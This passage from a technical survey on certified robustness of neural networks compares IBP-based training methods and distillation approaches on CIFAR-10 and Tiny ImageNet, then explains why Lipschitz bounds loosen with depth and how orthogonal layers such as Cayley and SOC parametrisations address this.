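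The position of the split also affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, moving more layers into the attacked part raised clean accuracy. It also raised the accuracy certified with MN-BaB, until that part became large. At 8/255, certified accuracy was highest with a single ReLU layer after the split.

A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball. It reached 62.98% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, about the same as SABR. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, it reached 22.16% at radius 1/255, compared with 20.46% for SABR.

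TAPS requires a lot of computation because it runs many attacks. According to Melis and colleagues' formulas, a SABR step with eight attack steps takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary training step. A TAPS step takes about 46 times as much when there are ten classes and half the computation comes after the split.

### IBP-R and mixtures of two losses

IBP-R trains on adversarial examples from a ball much larger than the one to be certified and adds an interval-bound penalty to discourage unstable ReLU units. In published results on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is close to SABR's at radius 2/255 but seven percentage points below plain IBP's at 8/255. This weak penalty therefore appears to be enough only at small radii.

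A simpler approach calculates the adversarial loss and the IBP loss for each image and mixes them. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced three such mixtures in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). The most widely used is MTL-IBP:

loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · IBP loss,

where α is between 0 and 1. In the two-class network, the adversarial loss at the worst input is 0.474 and the IBP loss is 0.974. With α = 0.5, the MTL-IBP loss is

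0.5 × 0.474 + 0.5 × 0.974 = 0.724.

With α = 0.01 it is

0.99 × 0.474 + 0.01 × 0.974 = 0.479,

which is only 0.005 above the true worst-case loss.

The choice of α has a similar effect on the gradient. Let t again be the weight of x1 in logit B. At t = 1, the slope of the adversarial loss with respect to t is 0.57 and that of the IBP loss is 1.56. The IBP term therefore contributes 73% of the combined slope at α = 0.5 and about 3% at α = 0.01. In a deep network, the IBP box can be hundreds of times too wide, which makes the IBP loss and its gradient far larger than in this example. Even a very small α can then strongly affect the weights.

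CC-IBP mixes the logit differences instead of the losses. It adds (1 − α) times their values at the adversarial point to α times their IBP bounds, then computes a single cross-entropy from the result. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a mixed margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α, which gives 0.680. All three mixtures range from adversarial training at α = 0 to IBP training at α = 1.

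De Palma and colleagues call losses with this property expressive, and argue that expressivity matters more than the exact form of the mixture. They also found that the α whose loss best matched a complete verifier's bounds did not always give the best network. This fits the TAPS results on MNIST, where the weight on the IBP term affected both verification and the accuracy of the estimate.

### Comparing the methods after equal tuning

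These methods have many settings, and most papers tuned them by hand to find one configuration that compared well with earlier work. CTBENCH (2025) implemented the methods in one library and searched a grid of settings for each benchmark, with up to 250 evaluations. Most methods reached higher certified accuracy than in their original papers. But CTBENCH tuned only for certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues found that this sometimes reduced clean accuracy considerably.

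Clean and certified accuracy trade off against each other, so one pair of numbers does not describe a method well. Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations where no other does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the seven-layer CNN7.

The search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. It jointly tuned the learning rate, the length of the ramp, the l1 penalty, the training radius, the attack and each method's own parameters. Each method had three runs of 100 trials per benchmark. During the search, Kaulen and colleagues measured certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, because a complete verifier would have been too slow. They then checked configurations from the resulting front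 with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations per method for comparison with earlier work, and the table shows the one with higher certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
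| | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
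| | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Earlier comparisons undertuned older methods. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and almost four of certified accuracy over its CTBENCH results. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, much of the improvement came from restoring κ (the weight on the clean loss) and using longer ramps. The newer methods also improved, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where SABR gained about ten points of clean accuracy and eight of certified accuracy. The newer methods still have a clear lead at the two small radii, where SABR tends to give the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy.

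CC-IBP performed about as well as MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and did better where clean accuracy was high, while Exp-IBP was slightly worse. At 8/255 the three were close, with MTL-IBP ahead.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has stalled. In the last column of the table, the four methods are less than one point apart, and plain IBP is highest. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32.04% with IBP in 2018. All four methods contributed to the combined Pareto front at this radius, so the main benefit of the newer losses is a few points of clean accuracy. One likely reason for the stall is that a large radius leaves little room to relax the interval bound. In the earlier tightness comparison, SABR's ratio almost matched IBP's at this radius, so the two methods were training similar networks. Certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 was also nearly equal, at 94.00% for IBP and 93.73% for MTL-IBP.

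### How far to trust the scores

Small differences in the table mean little. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search, so a lucky run could reach the front. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and they disregard smaller differences. SABR and MTL-IBP differ by only 0.1 points in certified accuracy at 2/255, well below that threshold.

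A larger problem is that researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. The chosen settings then partly reflect the peculiarities of those images, so the score overstates how well the method would do on new ones. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set, made up of a fifth of the training images, and used the test images only at the end. At 2/255, every front from this search was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all of them were. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Some of the drop may instead come from training on a fifth fewer images.

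The search may also have missed good configurations, because it ranked networks by what fast verifiers could certify, while unsound training often relies on a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN. Among the configurations on the fronts, the ranking from the fast verifiers agreed almost perfectly with the one from α,β-CROWN at 8/255, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the rank correlation was only 0.33.

Verification takes a large part of the compute. Checking SABR's front at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with the 1,000-second limit and 227 hours with a 100-second limit. Certified accuracies were somewhat lower with the shorter limit, but nearly the same configurations came out best. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend developing verification methods that need less compute instead of certifying a few more images with longer and longer time limits.

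Architecture also affects certified accuracy. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of CNN7, SABR's certified accuracy rose from 62.84% to 63.28% at 2/255 and from 34.12% to 34.95% at 8/255. In a smaller test at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues also got strong results with the wide network, but the standard CNN7 supplied more than half of SABR's combined front.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

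Two methods from 2026 train a certifiable network by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs instead of learning only from the correct labels. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is accurate but almost impossible to certify.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes one term of MTL-IBP. The teacher receives the unperturbed image and assigns a probability to each class. The student receives an adversarial example, found by attacking the student itself, and has to match those probabilities. The loss is

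(1 − α) · KL(teacher on clean image ‖ student on adversarial example) + α · IBP loss,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are equal. The teacher and the student have the same architecture, and the teacher's weights stay fixed.

For a fixed adversarial example, the gradient of the KL term with respect to each student logit is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. This is the gradient of ordinary adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. The KL term has a finite optimum, whereas the ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best difference between the student's logits is ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

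The other method, CC-DIST, comes from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. It adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for differences between the student's and teacher's internal features just before the final classification layers. For the student, the penalty uses a mixture of the features at an adversarial point and their interval bounds. The table gives clean and certified accuracy for both methods.

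| Benchmark | AD-CERT | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% / 35.84% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% / 28.19% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 benchmarks among the IBP-based methods discussed here, but it leads the configurations of Kaulen and colleagues by only about half a point. On Tiny ImageNet, their MTL-IBP network reaches 30.67% certified accuracy without a teacher, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT. Better tuning of an existing loss therefore improved certified accuracy more than the new loss did. Melis and colleagues tuned α by hand, guided partly by certified accuracy, so their scores may also be somewhat inflated.

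The evidence that the teacher helps is stronger at 8/255. Over three random seeds, AD-CERT certified 35.78% on average with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 35.05% and 0.90 for MTL-IBP in the same library. Using a teacher with ordinary training lowered certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%, and giving the teacher the adversarial example instead of the clean image lowered it to 35.03%.

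The comparison between the two distillation methods is less certain. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-DIST with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, it reached 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, 5.4 points below AD-CERT. The original CC-DIST paper reported 64.60% with its own settings, which narrows the gap to about 0.6 points. The published scores suggest a simple trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

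Even with distillation, training for certification at large radii lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's teacher classified 73.55% of clean images correctly, and the student 53.69%. The difference was about nine points at 2/255, and less than one point on MNIST.

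## Why Lipschitz bounds widen with depth and dimension

Interval bound propagation (IBP) suits l-infinity perturbations. For Euclidean perturbations, certificates usually rest on a Lipschitz bound, and the easiest one to compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms. This product also grows too fast with depth, because it multiplies the layers' maximum stretches even though they occur in different directions, whereas IBP is loose because it adds up the magnitudes of contributions that cancel.

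The product of two layers' spectral norms is an exact bound only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second layer stretches most.

Suppose one layer has the matrix diag(2, 1/2), which doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next has diag(1/2, 2), which does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Each spectral norm is 2, so the product bound is 4. For an even number L of these alternating layers, the true constant is still 1 but the bound is 2^L. With 20 layers the bound exceeds a million, and a margin of 1 certifies a radius of 0.0000007 instead of 0.71.

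IBP is exact on this network because each input reaches only one output, by a single path. The reverse holds for the stack of Hadamard matrices in the section on interval bounds, where IBP is loose and the norm product is exact.

### Random layers

Random weights have a similar effect. If every layer is an n×n matrix of independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1/n, the expected spectral norm of each layer is at most 2, a standard result that Zhou and Schoellig (2019) apply to networks in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*. For large n the norm is close to 2, so the product of the norms of ten layers is about 1,024.

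The norm of the ten matrices multiplied together is only about 5.3. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, study the distribution of the singular values of a product of s such matrices, called the Fuss–Catalan distribution. As n grows, the squared singular values fill the interval from 0 to

(s + 1)^(s + 1) / s^s.

For s = 1 the upper end is 4, and its square root is the norm of 2 for a single layer. For s = 10 the upper end is 28.5, and its square root is 5.34. Penson and Życzkowski work with complex matrices, but *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) gives the same formula for deep linear networks.

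A single singular value can lie far above the rest without changing the limiting distribution. For instance, random Markov matrices have the same limiting distribution of eigenvalues as Gaussian ones, but their largest eigenvalue stays at 1. *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value* (2024) shows that products of Gaussian matrices have no such outlier in the limit.

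| Layers | Product of the norms | Norm of the product | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.60 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.86 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.34 | 192 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 7.46 | about 140,000 |

The true norm grows slowly because a Gaussian layer of this kind preserves the length of a typical vector. If an input is chosen so that the first layer doubles its length, it leaves that layer in a direction independent of the second layer's weights, so the second layer hardly changes its length. The input that maximizes the total stretch generally doesn't maximize the stretch at each layer, and the total grows only as the square root of depth. Random orthogonal layers avoid this gap because their product is also orthogonal, so the true norm and the product of the layer norms are both 1.

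### Width and random ReLU networks

The overestimation factor hardly depends on width in these square linear networks once the layers are wide, but it does when the hidden layers are much wider than the input. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, analyse ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and N units in each hidden layer. The hidden weights have variance 2/N and the output weights variance 1. With one hidden layer, they prove that the true constant is very likely to lie between √d/5.7 and C√d, where C is a fixed number, so neither bound depends on the width N.

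The norm product grows with the number of hidden units N. For these variances it is about √2(√N + √d), where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, it rises from 156 at 10,000 hidden units to 1,428 at a million, while the true Lipschitz constant stays on the order of √100 = 10.

The excess comes from directions in which the hidden values cannot move. As long as no unit changes state, d = 100 inputs can move these values in at most 100 independent directions out of N. The output layer responds most strongly to one direction, but only about √(d/N) of a random direction's length lies in the space the inputs can reach, which reduces √N to √d.

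For deeper networks the theory is less precise. Geuchen and colleagues prove a lower bound of √d/4 for networks that are wide enough, and an upper bound that grows as (3√2)^L, where L is the number of hidden layers. It is not yet known how fast the true constant grows between these bounds.

### What the activation pattern changes

In a ReLU network, the slope at an input x is the matrix

W_K D_(K−1)(x) ··· D_1(x) W_1,

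where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The true Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all inputs. The norm product leaves the D matrices out, since none of them can enlarge a vector.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a loose bound even when the directions that successive layers stretch most line up, because it ignores which ReLUs can be active together. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two layers has spectral norm √2, which gives a bound of 2. A slope of 2 would require both units to be active at once, and no input activates both. Deleting the ReLUs leaves a linear network whose constant is also 2, so this constant is not always a lower bound on the original network's, although Zhou and Schoellig use it as a lower bound.

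*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) estimates how much the norm product overestimates the Lipschitz constant at each activation layer, assuming that every weight matrix has one dominant, random direction. Two random directions u and v in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, because the positive and negative terms in the sum of u_i·v_i nearly cancel. ReLU units can improve the alignment by switching off all the negative terms. The positive terms add up to 1/π, so even the best pattern of active units gives about a third of the stretch that the norm product allows. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so its norm product is too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. The overestimate per layer is smaller in real networks if their second-largest singular values are close to the largest, or if training has aligned the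 layers.

With other activation functions, the bound can be needlessly loose. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, is often listed as having Lipschitz constant 1. That bound is sound, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the exact constant is 1/4. Using 1 instead for nine sigmoid layers makes the network's bound about 262,000 (4⁹) times larger than necessary.

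Scaman and Virmaux also developed SeqLip, which accounts for part of the misalignment. It splits the product into pairs of neighbouring layers and finds the pattern of active units that makes each pair stretch its input most. They tested it on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, which are small enough for a grid search to closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Grid search | Norm product divided by grid search |
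|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

At ten layers, SeqLip reduces the gap by a factor of almost eight, but a factor of 144 remains. Larger networks have too many patterns to try, so Scaman and Virmaux search greedily and keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. This reduced the Lipschitz estimate for AlexNet from 36 million to 5.5 million, but 5.5 million is not a guaranteed bound because a greedy search can miss the worst pattern.

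### The gap in trained networks

Nobody can compute the true Lipschitz constant of a large network, but it is at least as large as the steepest slope at any input. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) therefore compares the norm product with the steepest slope among the training images. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, the norm product is larger by about 40 orders of magnitude. It is already about 10^27 before training.

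The gap between the norm product bound and the steepest slope also widens during training. After the 60th pass through the data, the bound grew roughly as the number of passes to the power 7.3, and the steepest slope as the number of passes to the power 0.5. By these trends, the bound grows by a factor of about 20 from pass 60 to pass 90, and the slope by a factor of 1.2. The gap also widened with depth in small trained networks with two to five hidden layers, where the bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3 and the steepest slope as depth to the power 2.0.

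A sample of inputs can miss the steepest point, so part of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude might come from the sampling. Khromov and Singh looked for steeper points in a similar, smaller network, ResNet18, by mixing the 1,000 images with the highest slopes. This shifted the distribution of slopes upwards by less than a factor of two. They also trained a classifier with two inputs, so that they could sample the whole input region densely. The steepest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 across the whole region, while the norm product was 389. The slope was highest near the decision boundary, and some training points lay close to it. These results are good evidence that the norm product causes most of the gap, but they do not prove it for ResNet50.

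### Residual blocks

ResNets contain a further source of looseness. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network g:

r(x) = x + g(x).

A residual block computes x + g(x), so if g has Lipschitz constant K, the block has a constant of at most 1 + K. Even if every g were 1-Lipschitz, each block would double the bound, and the 16 blocks of a ResNet50 would multiply it by 65,536.

If g has Lipschitz constant K, the residual block x + g(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + K. This bound is exact only if some change in the input makes g change by K times as much in the same direction. With g(x) = −x, the block outputs 0 for every input, but the bound is still 2. If g rotates a two-dimensional input by 90 degrees, x and g(x) are perpendicular and the true constant is √2. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification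 on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) argues for this reason that 1 + K is unlikely to be tight even when K is exact.

The LiResNet architecture addresses this by making g a single convolution and placing the activation function after the block instead of inside it. The block x + Conv(x) is then linear and equals one convolution whose kernel has an extra 1 at its centre for each channel. A program can compute the spectral norm of this combined convolution directly instead of adding separate Lipschitz constants for x and Conv(x). For g(x) = −x, it would return 0.

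An ordinary convolution can represent the same functions as a linear residual block, but Hu and colleagues argue that the two train differently because the block's added input helps gradients pass through many layers. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, their network's certified accuracy rose with depth, whereas three earlier architectures gained nothing from extra layers. Making the blocks linear removes the looseness inside each one, but the bound for the whole network is still a product of the block bounds, so training has to keep that product small.

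### Attention

Transformers that use the usual dot-product attention have no finite norm product, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer receives a sequence of vectors called tokens and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. In dot-product attention, the weights depend on products between tokens, so the layer multiplies its input by weights that also depend on the input.

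Three tokens that are single numbers, t, a and −a, are enough to show the problem. With all weight matrices equal to 1, the output for the first token is the average of the three numbers with weights proportional to exp(t²), exp(ta) and exp(−ta). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in t moves weight from −a to a, and the slope of the output with respect to t is

(1 + 2a²)/3.

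The slope is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it has no upper limit. If the size of the tokens is limited, the slope is bounded, but it can still grow with the square of that limit.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) replaces the dot products in self-attention with negative squared distances between transformed tokens. The resulting layer has a finite Lipschitz constant if it uses the same weight matrix for both tokens in a comparison, but Brau and colleagues note that its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. The later LipsFormer compares tokens by scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their size. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a token's entries and so amplifies without limit as that spread approaches zero.

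These changes have not made transformers competitive in certification. Hu and colleagues tried several Lipschitz versions of attention, and none came close to LiResNet in certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. So far, Lipschitz constraints on transformers have been more useful for keeping training stable than for certification.

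### Better estimates for a fixed network

Several methods compute a tighter bound for a network that is already trained. The best known is LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. It relies on a property of ReLU that the norm product does not use. If a unit's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δy between 0 and Δz, and therefore

Δy · (Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

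LipSDP multiplies this inequality by a non-negative number λ for each unit and adds the results over the whole network. It then searches for the smallest γ for which some choice of λ values makes the sum guarantee that the squared output change is at most γ times the squared input change. The Lipschitz bound is √γ. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) states that no known polynomial-time method gives a tighter bound for activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1.

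The optimisation is too slow for large networks because its matrix has a row for every input, hidden unit and output. ECLipsE-Fast avoids this optimisation by using a formula to set the λ values one layer at a time, which takes about one norm calculation per layer. Syed and Hu show that the norm product also corresponds to a particular choice of λ, so the three methods differ only in how good their λ values are.

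With a ReLU layer between diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2), the diagonal example still has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but the norm product is 4. ECLipsE-Fast uses λ = 1/4 for both units and returns 2.87. LipSDP allows a different λ for each unit, and with λ = 1/4 for one and λ = 4 for the other it returns exactly 1. ECLipsE-GC, one of the variants Syed and Hu propose, also gives each unit its own λ, but computes it from row sums of a matrix and finds the exact value here without optimisation.

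The improvement is smaller on trained and random networks. For four three-layer MNIST networks, the best of the new variants lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.79 to 17.32. For a random 100-layer network, ECLipsE-GC lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64 and took less time. No variant was best everywhere, so Syed and Hu suggest computing all of them and keeping the smallest bound.

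Even LipSDP returns a bound of 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its inequality does not contain the biases, so the bound must hold for every choice of them. With biases of 1, the network becomes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), where both units are active for x between −1 and 1 and the slope is 2. To get a bound of 1 for the original network, a method has to account for which units can be active together.

### Local bounds

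A certificate at one input only needs a Lipschitz constant that holds inside the perturbation ball. In the last example, the second unit is inactive for all inputs between 1.5 and 2.5, so it passes on no change. Removing its weights leaves one path with slope 1, so the local bound is exact. In a large network, a verifier can use interval bounds to find units that stay inactive throughout the ball, then delete their rows and columns from the weight matrices before computing the spectral norms.

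These norms differ from input to input, so a local constant, unlike a global one, must be recalculated for each image, and during training for each image at every step. Hu and colleagues give this extra computation as a reason to prefer global bounds, and add that training with local bounds may require a bounded activation function. Such a function is also flat above an upper limit, so more units stay constant over the ball.

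Local Lipschitz bounds matter most for networks that were not trained with the global bound. Hu and colleagues cite a result that the global bound has the same potential to certify inputs as the local bound when the network is trained for certification with the global bound. Training can adapt the weights to the global bound, much as IBP training adapts them to intervals.

### Why a better estimate is not enough

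Even the exact Lipschitz constant would certify only small radii for ordinary networks. ResNet18's steepest slope over random samples of 400,000 ImageNet images averaged 262, so no sound global constant can be much lower. With L = 262, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 10/(√2 × 262), or about 0.027. Certifying the radius Hu and colleagues use, 36/255 or about 0.141, would take a margin of 52.

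A better estimate can still help considerably on a small network. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, reducing the computed Lipschitz constant to the steepest slope they found would have raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to nearly 0.5, about half the size of the median successful attack.

Ordinary training does not push the certified radius up, because cross-entropy rewards a larger margin, while the radius depends on the margin divided by L. As with interval bounds, scaling up the last layer's weights lowers the loss on images that the network already classifies correctly but leaves every radius unchanged. Khromov and Singh found that the steepest slope and the norm product both kept rising during training. Brau and colleagues conclude that useful certificates need a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance and a loss that pushes the decision boundary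 away from the training inputs.

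## Linear and convolutional layers with Lipschitz constant 1

A network built only from 1-Lipschitz layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so its certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The tightness of this bound depends on how the layers meet the constraint.

The easiest way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weight matrix by its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing by the largest sets it to 1 but leaves any smaller ones below 1. An orthogonal matrix, by contrast, has only singular values of 1, and so does any product of orthogonal matrices, so multiplying the layers' norms gives the exact norm of the product.

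### What division by the spectral norm loses

The difference grows with depth. The table compares stacks of ten linear 2×2 layers, each with spectral norm 1, so the norm product is 1 in every row.

| Layers | Largest stretch of the stack | Smallest stretch | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular values 1 and 0.5, same directions in every layer | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
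| Singular values 1 and 0.5, directions swapped at every layer | 0.031 | 0.031 | 32 |

In the second row, the bound is exact, but the stack shrinks one of its two inputs almost to zero. In the third row, each direction shrinks by half in five of the ten layers, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1/32. If the directions are random, a typical vector shrinks by a quarter per layer, to about 6% of its original length after ten layers.

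Wide random layers do worse. Dividing each of the ten Gaussian matrices in the previous section by its spectral norm reduces the norm of their product from 5.34 to about 0.005. A network whose outputs change so little with its input has tiny margins, and therefore tiny certified radii.

Training suffers too, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same matrices in reverse order, so the layers nearest the input receive the smallest gradients. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) call this gradient norm attenuation in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*.

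In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Trockman and Kolter (2021) compared orthogonal layers with layers divided by their spectral norm in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network reached 75.33% clean accuracy and 59.16% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 with orthogonal layers, compared with 71.69% and 55.71% with layers divided by their spectral norm.

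A layer's weight matrix can be orthogonal only if the layer has as many outputs as inputs. A layer with more outputs can still preserve the length of every input, but one with fewer outputs has to discard some directions. Suppose one layer maps x to (x, 0) and the next keeps only the second coordinate. Both have spectral norm 1, but the output is always 0. The product of the layers' norms can therefore overestimate the Lipschitz constant of a network whose layers widen and then narrow. ReLU activations also discard part of the signal, so most 1-Lipschitz networks use length-preserving functions such as MaxMin, which the next section covers.

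### A penalty that pulls weights towards orthogonality

Cisse and colleagues took the mildest approach in 2017 with Parseval networks, which leave the weights free and add a penalty to the loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1.

Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on this penalty is an old algorithm in disguise. With the step size and β both equal to 1/2, one step replaces W by

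W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which is the iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to W. It leaves the directions of W alone and changes each singular value σ to (3σ − σ³)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Near 1, each step roughly squares the error. Convergence is certain if all singular values start above 0 and at most 1, which rescaling W at the start ensures for any invertible matrix.

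During training, however, each update on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is only time for a few steps to correct this before the next update. The weights end up close to orthogonal, but this isn't guaranteed, so a certificate still needs a separate bound on every layer's norm.

### Maps that always return a 1-Lipschitz matrix

Most later methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it with a fixed formula that gives a 1-Lipschitz matrix for every θ. The gradient passes through the formula to θ. After training, the weights can be computed once and stored, so a fully connected layer of this kind needs no extra computation at prediction time.

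| Method | Weights computed from θ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Björck | repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), starting from a rescaled θ | orthogonal in the limit |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | orthogonal |
| Cholesky | θL^(−T), where L is lower triangular and LLᵀ = θᵀθ | orthogonal |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ | orthogonal |
| SOC | exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + ···, where A = θ − θᵀ | orthogonal in the limit |
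| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows | orthogonal |
| AOL | θD, where D is diagonal with D_ii = (Σ_j \|θᵀθ\|_ij)^(−1/2) | 1-Lipschitz, often nearly orthogonal |

The Cayley map starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, which means that Aᵀ = −A. Transposing Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ therefore swaps the signs of A and gives Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Multiplying the two,

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

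The two middle factors commute because their product in either order is I − A². The factors then cancel, leaving QᵀQ = I. The inverse of I + A always exists. If (I + A)v = 0 for some real vector v, then vᵀv + vᵀAv = 0. Since vᵀAv = 0 for every skew-symmetric A, it follows that vᵀv = 0 and therefore v = 0.

For a 2×2 example, let θ have rows (3, 1) and (0.5, 2). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and

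- I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1);
- (I + A)⁻¹ has the same rows divided by 1.25;
- Q, their product, has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

Each row of Q has length 1, the rows are perpendicular, and Q rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. Of the four numbers in θ, only the difference between the two off-diagonal entries affects the result. If that difference is a, the angle is 2·arctan(a), which approaches 180 degrees but never reaches it. In general, the Cayley map cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out all reflections. Multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s can produce these missing matrices, but Trockman and Kolter found no benefit from this.

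*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses the exponential of A, which also reaches the 180-degree rotation. A program has to cut off the infinite series for exp(A), and Singla and Feizi prove that the sum of the first k terms differs from exp(A) by at most ‖A‖^k / k!, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm. With ‖A‖ at most 1.8 and twelve terms, the error is below 0.0000025.

LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) keeps the singular vectors of θ and sets all its singular values to 1, as the Björck iteration does in the limit. It computes the inverse square root by Newton's method, which is slow and can fail. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that LOT layers with a common random initialisation were not orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

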